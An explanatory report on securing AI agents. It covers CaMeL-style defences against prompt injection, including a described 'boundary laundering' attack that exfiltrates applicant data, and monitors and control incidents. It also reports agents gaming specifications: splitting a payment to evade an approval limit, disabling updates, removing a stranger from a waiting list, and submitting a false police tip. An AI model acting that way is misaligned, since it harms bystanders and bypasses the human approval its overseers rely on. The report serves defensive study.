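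*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order. When the program needs information from an email, it calls the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the reading model's answers. The email can't add a step to the program because the planning model never receives the email's contents.

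Separating the models stops an attacker from changing the steps a program takes, but not the values used in those steps. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads messages from a chat channel, uses the reading model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. Someone who posts their own address as Bob's in the channel will receive the message, even though the program runs exactly as written.

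CaMeL therefore attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its inputs and their labels. In CaMeL, these labels are called capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access by themselves, but they address the same weakness by showing whose authority each value carries.

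Labels also have to survive calculation. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, ranks values at four levels, from most to least trusted: constants in the program, details from the user's request, results from outside tools, and answers from the reading model. If ℓ(x) is the level of a value x, with higher numbers for less trusted values, a value z that the program computes from x and y has the level

ℓ(z) = max(ℓ(x), ℓ(y))

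A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. One sample policy in CaMeLoT forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

### An account number from the supplier register

To use this method, the manufacturer could give its agent a fourth tool, which looks up verified bank details in the company's supplier register but can't change them. It would then set the policy that the account number in every payment must come from the register. For an ordinary invoice, the planning model might write a program like this:

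```
invoice = reading_model(email, "order number, amount")
order   = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)
account = look_up_account(order.supplier)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account, order.amount)
```

The attacker's notice about a new account now has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program never takes an account number from an email. Even if the planning model had written a program that took the number from an email, the policy would have blocked the payment.

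The same policy stops the false invoice from the bearings supplier's hacked email account. That email contained no hidden instruction, so even a model immune to prompt injection might have paid the invoice. Information-flow control keeps the account number in the email from reaching the payment tool, so it doesn't need to determine whether the email is a lie, an instruction or an honest mistake.

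The program uses the order number from the email to find the supplier and then the account. Under a strict version of the rule for labels, the account number from the register would therefore inherit the email's low level of trust, and the policy would block every payment. The manufacturer has to make an exception by declaring that it trusts whatever account the register returns, no matter how the program found the entry.

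Garby warns that information-flow systems often relax their own guarantees in this way to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine these exceptions closely. Here the exception lets the sender of an email influence which open order the agent pays, and perhaps get it paid before the goods arrive. The money would still go to the verified account of a real supplier, which is a much smaller problem. The exception would be dangerous if the agent could also update the register from emails, or if a clerk did so without phoning the supplier.

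### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and on groups of agents. They divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinating agent to assign their tasks. They then ran all 949 cases with no protection, with CaMeL on each agent, and with their own extension, multi-CaMeL. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

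| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

CaMeL helped most with the models that were most vulnerable without it. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without protection probably reflects limited ability rather than resistance, since the model completed only 27.8 percent of ordinary tasks and may have been no better at completing the attacker's. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may have scored perfectly because the benchmark's attacks were too weak, not because it is immune to stronger ones.

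They also ran CaMeL without any policies on values. The results therefore show that attackers rarely managed to change an agent's steps, but not whether they could have changed an account number inside a permitted payment. The manufacturer's protection against that would come from the register policy, which these tests did not cover.

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step industrial work, applying it to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Developers also have to document the exact format of each tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before any tool has returned results.

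Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program already provides for, while an ordinary agent can read a result, notice that it needs another step and take it. A CaMeL agent cannot properly carry out a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", because the steps are in the email. In the rent task described earlier, CaMeL blocked even the correct new amount, probably because the amount came from the landlord's notice.

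A fixed program works well for ordinary invoices because nearly all of them need the same few steps. But the manufacturer bought an agent to handle the unusual ones. The planning model can include steps for predictable problems, but an employee would have to handle any others.

### Gaps between agents and inside programs

The few attacks in the table that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In the clearest demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator treated the details as untrusted and had its reading model summarise them, but then put the summary into its written instruction to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated this text as a request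 from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted data had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data.

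Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The instruction must not depend on anything a tool returned. The values keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planning model can refer to them by name but can't read them. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

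The manufacturer faces the same choice if it splits its agent into three. If the reading agent passes the invoice details to the matching agent as a paragraph of text, it may also pass on the attacker's notice. If it passes an order number and an amount as labelled values, the matching agent's planning model never receives the text.

Other gaps remain inside a single agent. A program may branch, for example by paying an invoice if the amounts match and sending it to an employee if they don't. An attacker can influence which branch the program takes but can't add a new one, so the harm depends on what the existing branches do.

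Garby and two co-authors point out that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some indirect influences on a value. Suppose a program sets a variable called "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, although its value depended on the email. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it uses the same interpreter. A stricter interpreter could fix this implementation flaw, but it would probably treat more values as untrusted and block more legitimate work.

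CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent might work for an hour before the interpreter blocks the last step. CaMeLoT addresses this by checking the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states, which a tool called a model checker searches exhaustively for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and can rewrite the program. The rules can cover a whole sequence of actions. For example, the manufacturer could require that every invoice ends in either a payment or a referral to an employee. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

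None of these systems protects the content of the text a model writes. If the finance manager asks for a summary of the day's emails, the reading model has to write it, and an attacker's email can make the summary false. The interpreter can label the summary as untrusted and keep it away from the payment tool, but a manager who believes it might still make a bad decision.

### An old idea that guidance rarely names

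Information-flow control is about as old as the modern statement of least privilege. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) appeared a year after Saltzer and Schroeder's survey. It describes classes of information, the permitted flows between them, and a rule for classifying a result that combines several inputs. The maximum in CaMeLoT's formula is a simple case of that rule. Nikolaou and colleagues trace CaMeL's data tracking to this line of work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that leak private data, also cites Denning's paper.

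Two of the main official documents on agents do not mention it by name. CAISI's January request lists least privilege and zero trust as borrowed practices, but "agent design patterns with trusted models" as a novel approach. If that phrase covers designs like CaMeL, as seems likely, CAISI classified an approach that is partly fifty years old as new.

The Five Eyes guidance contains some of this idea. The agencies recommend controls against data loss, and they want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. They also write that agents based on language models should "consider the trust level of data sources" when making decisions. But this leaves the judgement to the model, the part of the system that an attacker can confuse, whereas CaMeL gives it to an interpreter that instructions in an email cannot manipulate.

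The omission may be partly practical, since companies already own software for managing identities and permissions, whereas CaMeL is a research system and requires someone to decide which sources to trust for each tool. The manufacturer could get much of the benefit without CaMeL by building a payment tool that takes a supplier number instead of a bank account number and looks up the account itself. An agent using that tool could not enter an account number from an email.

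David C's post comes closer to naming the idea because it refers designers to the CaMeL paper and to safeguards that do not rely on a language model. The NCSC published the post five months before the Five Eyes guidance, which the NCSC also helped write.

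## Permitted actions that nobody intended

With a register of verified accounts, the accounts-payable agent can no longer send money to a fraudster's account, but it can still do harm when no fraudster is involved. Suppose the bearings supplier sends a genuine invoice for 14,700 euros, which matches the purchase order. The amount is above the agent's limit of 5,000 euros, so the invoice should go to the finance employee, who is on holiday until after the due date. But the manager has told the agent to pay matching invoices on time. The agent pays the supplier 4,900 euros on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which settles the invoice while keeping every payment below the limit.

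Each payment is within the agent's permissions and goes to a verified account. Nobody has tampered with the model or hidden instructions in an email, and the supplier receives the right amount. But the company wanted a person to review every large bill before paying it, and nobody reviewed this one. If the bearings had been faulty, the employee would have withheld the money.

### Specification gaming

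This is a case of specification gaming, because the agent met the goal as the manager stated it but defeated part of the goal's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give another example, in which an agent disables security updates to maximise a system's uptime (the share of time it is running).

This can look like success. If a hypothetical system needs a ten-minute restart every month for updates, it is down for two hours a year and its uptime is 99.977 percent. Without updates, uptime rises to 100 percent and stays there until an attacker uses a flaw that an update would have fixed.

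Let V(a) be the value of an action a to the person who set the task, and U(a) its score on the measure that person wrote down. The agent looks for the action with the highest U. Differences between U and V are harmless as long as both rank the available actions in the same order. Gaming becomes possible when the agent can reach an action that scores higher on U, but lower on V, than the one the person had in mind. A new tool or a more capable model can therefore expose a fault in an instruction that used to work well.

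The usual fix is to add a constraint, such as requiring the agent to install every security update within seven days. The agencies want developers to include security constraints alongside performance goals, and to use adversarial testing to detect gaming. But a constraint is also a specification, so an agent could game it too, for example by installing each update promptly but repeatedly postponing the restart that makes it take effect.

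Agents can also misunderstand an unclear task, which the agencies describe as a common risk. Clearer wording helps prevent misunderstandings but may do little about an agent that has found a loophole. Reviewers often can't tell from a log of actions whether the agent misunderstood the task or found a loophole.

### A place on a waiting list

One 2026 case came from ordinary use. On 10 August, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed bookings in a gym's system without approval, to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. In a notice published the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not reverse it. The directorate classed the behaviour as specification gaming.

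In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes more of the ABC's account. The user, Andrew, was fourth on the list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, then told Andrew it had done so to test its capabilities. Schneier had been using this kind of story in talks as a hypothetical example of an "AI genie".

These details make the directorate's label less certain. Removing one person would only move Andrew from fourth place to third, so the agent had hardly met the goal. The agent may have taken a question about what was possible as permission to try it. A human assistant would probably have known not to experiment on another customer's booking.

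The case also raises doubts about the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, which the directorate repeats in its notice. Few tasks seem less risky than booking a gym class, but this one harmed a stranger who had not chosen to use an agent. The directorate's other advice fits the case better. It asks people to review agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services, and tells companies that run online services to check their own software for weaknesses.

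### Anthropic's account of unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites and servers during tests and internal work. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

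Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an action that was permitted but unwanted. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a page with a police tip form about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

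A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Its instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

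Whoever wrote the instructions tried to list the harmful actions and missed one. The Five Eyes agencies recommend such "do-not-do" rules, but together with clear and constrained objectives. An objective limited to reading pages would have ruled out using the tip form, even if nobody had thought of the police. It might also have ruled out many of the example tasks that the test was meant to produce.

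In a cyber security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Incidents in tests suggest that an agent can overstep without an attacker, but they are poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would do so, because testers often give agents more freedom than a company would.

### How US agencies define a control incident

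In October 2026, US agencies named such events "control incidents". NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the measures may define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

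"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The agencies therefore don't treat prompt injection or a planted backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident, since the agent was following somebody's instruction. It is not a control incident if the accounts-payable agent pays a fraudster because of an injected email. The three payments of 4,900 euros could well be one, because they bypassed the approval that the company relied on for oversight.

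By including implicit policies, the agencies cover actions like the police tip, which no written instruction ruled out. But an operator may discover an implicit policy only after an agent has broken it. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

They also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, the agent might schedule the three payments, and the employee might return in time to cancel them. The company would lose nothing but would learn that its approval rule has a gap.

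Many of the recommended preparations are familiar, such as least privilege, restricted network access and a way to stop an agent quickly. But operators should also design their controls expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, as security teams usually expect attackers to do. They should also give affected outsiders, such as the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, a way to report incidents.

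### Three payments under the limit

The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may chain actions together in unanticipated sequences that turn minor errors into major problems. The manufacturer's limit of 5,000 euros offers no protection against this, because the payment service applies it to each request separately. The service would do better to remember earlier payments. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the payments against one purchase order, it could allow payment number n without approval only if

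a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 5,000

The first 4,900 euros would still go out. The second payment would bring the total to 9,800 euros, so the service would hold it and the third payment for the employee. To stop the first payment as well, the service could compare the value of the whole order with the limit.

The manufacturer has to decide which payments to add together. A monthly total for each supplier would catch a large purchase split into several orders, but it would also hold up three genuine, unrelated invoices of 4,900 euros. A total for each order would let those invoices through but miss the split purchase.

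### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out the limits of such rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that check each step of a running program and stop the program before a step that would break a policy. A payment service that keeps a running total works this way.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. It must judge each run of the program on its own, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs. Every breach must occur after a finite number of steps. And once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later may repair the breach. If p(s) means that a sequence of steps s complies with the policy, this last condition is

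not p(s) ⇒ not p(st)

for every continuation t. Computer scientists call policies that meet all three conditions safety properties. The running total is one, because the breach would occur at the second payment and no later payment could undo it.

The monitor needs to store only a state that summarises the parts of the history that matter for the rule. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the state records only whether the program has read one. For the payments, the state is the total so far.

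Some reasonable policies don't meet the conditions. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that the agent eventually pays every genuine invoice. The agent might still pay an overdue invoice later, and a monitor that only blocks actions can't make a payment happen. Rules about information flow don't meet the conditions either, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. CaMeL enforces a stricter rule about labels, which its interpreter can check step by step.

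Schneider's framework also shows why a company has to write its rules in advance. Suppose the manager had agreed with the supplier to pay a 14,700-euro bill in three instalments. The payments would look the same as the ones nobody wanted, and a monitor that checks only payments would have to treat the two cases alike. Before the agent acts, the company therefore has to record the difference where the monitor can check it, for example by listing the instalments in the purchase order, and write a rule that uses this information. A monitor can't apply the rule "do nothing the manager would object to" unless somebody translates it into steps the monitor can detect. A language model could guess what the manager would object to, but there would be no guarantee that it guessed correctly.

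*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. For example, a customer service agent may have to verify a customer's identity before opening their records. Agent-C translates such rules into logic, and a solver checks each tool call against them while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call.

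The researchers tested the system on customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent with GPT-5. Task completion also rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent with Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent with GPT-5. The design should produce perfect compliance if the translation and the solver are correct, but this result doesn't show whether the system prevents harm that the rules don't mention.

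### Comparison with an insider

Companies have long dealt with employees who misuse access they are supposed to have. Access control does little against these insiders, so companies also vet people before hiring them, threaten them with punishment, hold them legally liable and monitor what they do. Some of these measures apply to agents much better than others.

Testing is the counterpart of vetting, and in some ways it is better, because a developer can put a model through a thousand staged temptations, which no employer can do with a job candidate. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, researchers gave Claude control of an email account with access to all of a fictional company's emails. Later work by Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance from cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model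 or steer a human coworker. The researchers want developers to use concrete cases, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, to develop measurements and safeguards.

Testing is less reliable than it looks if agents behave better when they appear to be under evaluation. Test results also go out of date quickly, because a vendor's model update may change every copy of the agent at once.

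Deterrence hardly applies to an agent, which has no job or reputation to lose. Developers can penalise unwanted behaviour in training, but this works by changing the model rather than deterring it. An agent that did take the threat of a shutdown into account might misrepresent its actions, which the Five Eyes agencies list as a risk.

The agencies recommend trust scores for agents, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These rules limit what the agent can do next, so although they resemble discipline, they work even if the score itself doesn't influence the agent's behavior.

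Liability for an agent's actions falls on the company that runs the agent or on its vendor. This gives them a reason to restrict the agent, but unlike a clerk's own liability, which can influence the clerk, it can't influence the agent at the moment of decision.

Monitoring carries over best. A company can record every tool call an agent makes, while recording a clerk's every keystroke would meet strong objections. Agent logs can still raise privacy concerns because they may include other people's emails, and CAISI asked in its request whether monitoring raises legal or privacy problems. Odd working hours or attempts to hide activity may expose an insider, but these signs are less useful for an agent, which works at all hours and may be quite open about its actions, as the gym-booking agent was. That openness helps only if somebody reads the agent's report in time to act on it.

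### Actions that can be undone

The Five Eyes agencies conclude that, until security practices mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Reversibility is attractive because it lets organisations undo a bad result they did not predict, provided someone recognises it in time.

As part of this advice, the agencies want developers to include versioning and rollback for the agent itself, so that an operator can return to a version that behaved well. But reinstalling an earlier version would not recover a payment or restore a place on a waiting list. CAISI's question about undoing unwanted actions also covered sequences of such actions.

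Sequences of actions are harder to undo because other people may have acted on the results. If the gym had already given the freed place to someone else, giving that place back to the first customer would have meant removing the new one.

The manufacturer could make payments easier to reverse by holding each one until the following afternoon. The delay would do little harm, since suppliers usually allow several weeks for payment, and anyone who noticed the first instalment could cancel it before the money left. But the hold achieves nothing if the only person who looks at the list is on holiday. Some of the work agents do also can't wait a day, such as shutting off a compromised computer.

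### More permissions in stages

The agencies' advice to extend access and autonomy in stages raises the question of how long a stage should last. Suppose the agent has made n payments without a bad one, and each payment has the same independent chance of being bad. The highest rate of bad payments that is still consistent with this record, at 95 percent confidence, is about

3 / n

After 300 good payments, the manufacturer can be fairly confident only that the rate of bad payments is below 1 percent. At 300 payments a month, that could still mean up to three bad ones a month on average. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the manufacturer would need 3,000 good payments, which would take ten months.

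The calculation also holds only if conditions stay the same, but the next stage is meant to change them. An agent that has paid only invoices below 500 euros may never have had to wait for an approval, so its record doesn't show how it would act when the approver is away. The agencies advise developers to test agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and access. For the manufacturer, this would mean including a late approval, a duplicate invoice and an order with a missing number in each stage, rather than waiting for them to turn up.

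### Drift from the goal

The agencies' check for goal drift compares an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline. It might catch an agent that started on an invoice and ended up reorganising the mailbox. It would probably miss specification gaming, because an agent that splits an invoice to pay it on time still has the goal the manager approved. The agent that disables updates has not drifted from its goal either.

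The agencies' advice to compare behaviour with a baseline is more promising here. If the manufacturer normally makes one payment for each invoice, three payments against one order in three days would stand out, and the monitoring software could pause the agent after the second. The comparison requires a record of normal behaviour from before the problem began. If the agent had been splitting invoices since its first week, the baseline would include the splitting.

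### Looking for hazards in the whole system

To find such problems in advance, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agencies argue that checking each component separately is not enough, because risks in agent systems often come from interactions between components. In the invoice example, the payment service, the agent and the approval rule all worked as specified.

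The analysts begin with the losses the organisation wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. For the manufacturer, the losses might be paying money it doesn't owe and losing a supplier. The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The manager instructs the agent, the agent instructs the payment service, and the manager sees a bank statement at the end of the month. The analysts consider four ways each instruction in the diagram could be hazardous. The table applies all four to the agent's instruction to make a payment.

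| How the instruction can be hazardous | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | It leaves a genuine invoice unpaid, and the supplier stops delivering |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It pays a large invoice in parts without approval |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays before the goods arrive |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps paying a monthly fee after the contract ends |

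Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could come about. The agent might pay a large invoice in parts because its instruction mentions the due date but not the purpose of the approval, nobody approves invoices during the employee's holidays, and the agent cannot report that an approval is late. The manufacturer could write the rule about the running total. It could also name a deputy for the employee, which would be cheaper and would remove the agent's reason for splitting the invoice.

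STPA-Sec extends the method to security, and analysts use a related method, CAST, to investigate past incidents. The agencies recommend STPA and CAST for dealing with safety and security together, but they don't give an example of analyzing an agent. STPA depends on the analysts' imagination, and it suits an agent with three tools much better than a general assistant, which might give thousands of different instructions.

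### Safety or security

Some security specialists may object that all of this is safety, not security, because nobody attacked the manufacturer or stole a password. In their view, an agent that splits invoices has a design fault that its engineers should repair. Security teams are trained to think about adversaries and have enough to do without taking responsibility for every accident involving an AI system.

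The October practices give this objection some support. NIST and its partners distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is an information system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative. But the agencies note that control incidents can also occur outside computer security, for example as unauthorised financial transactions.

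In January, CAISI took a broader view and counted harm from uncompromised models as a security risk. Its definition depends on what is harmed, regardless of who caused the harm. The US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST and its partners quote, also does not require an attacker, since it covers violations of a security policy or an acceptable use policy. The idea is old, since Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors.

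CAISI's view is more practical for prevention, because the running total works equally well against a fraudster who splits an invoice and an agent that does so by itself. The objection is stronger after an incident. A security team usually responds to a break-in by looking for the intruder, closing the way in and changing the passwords. It would find no intruder or stolen password behind the three payments and might close the case, but the manufacturer would still need somebody to stop the agent, look for other invoices it had split, and change the instruction that led it to split them.
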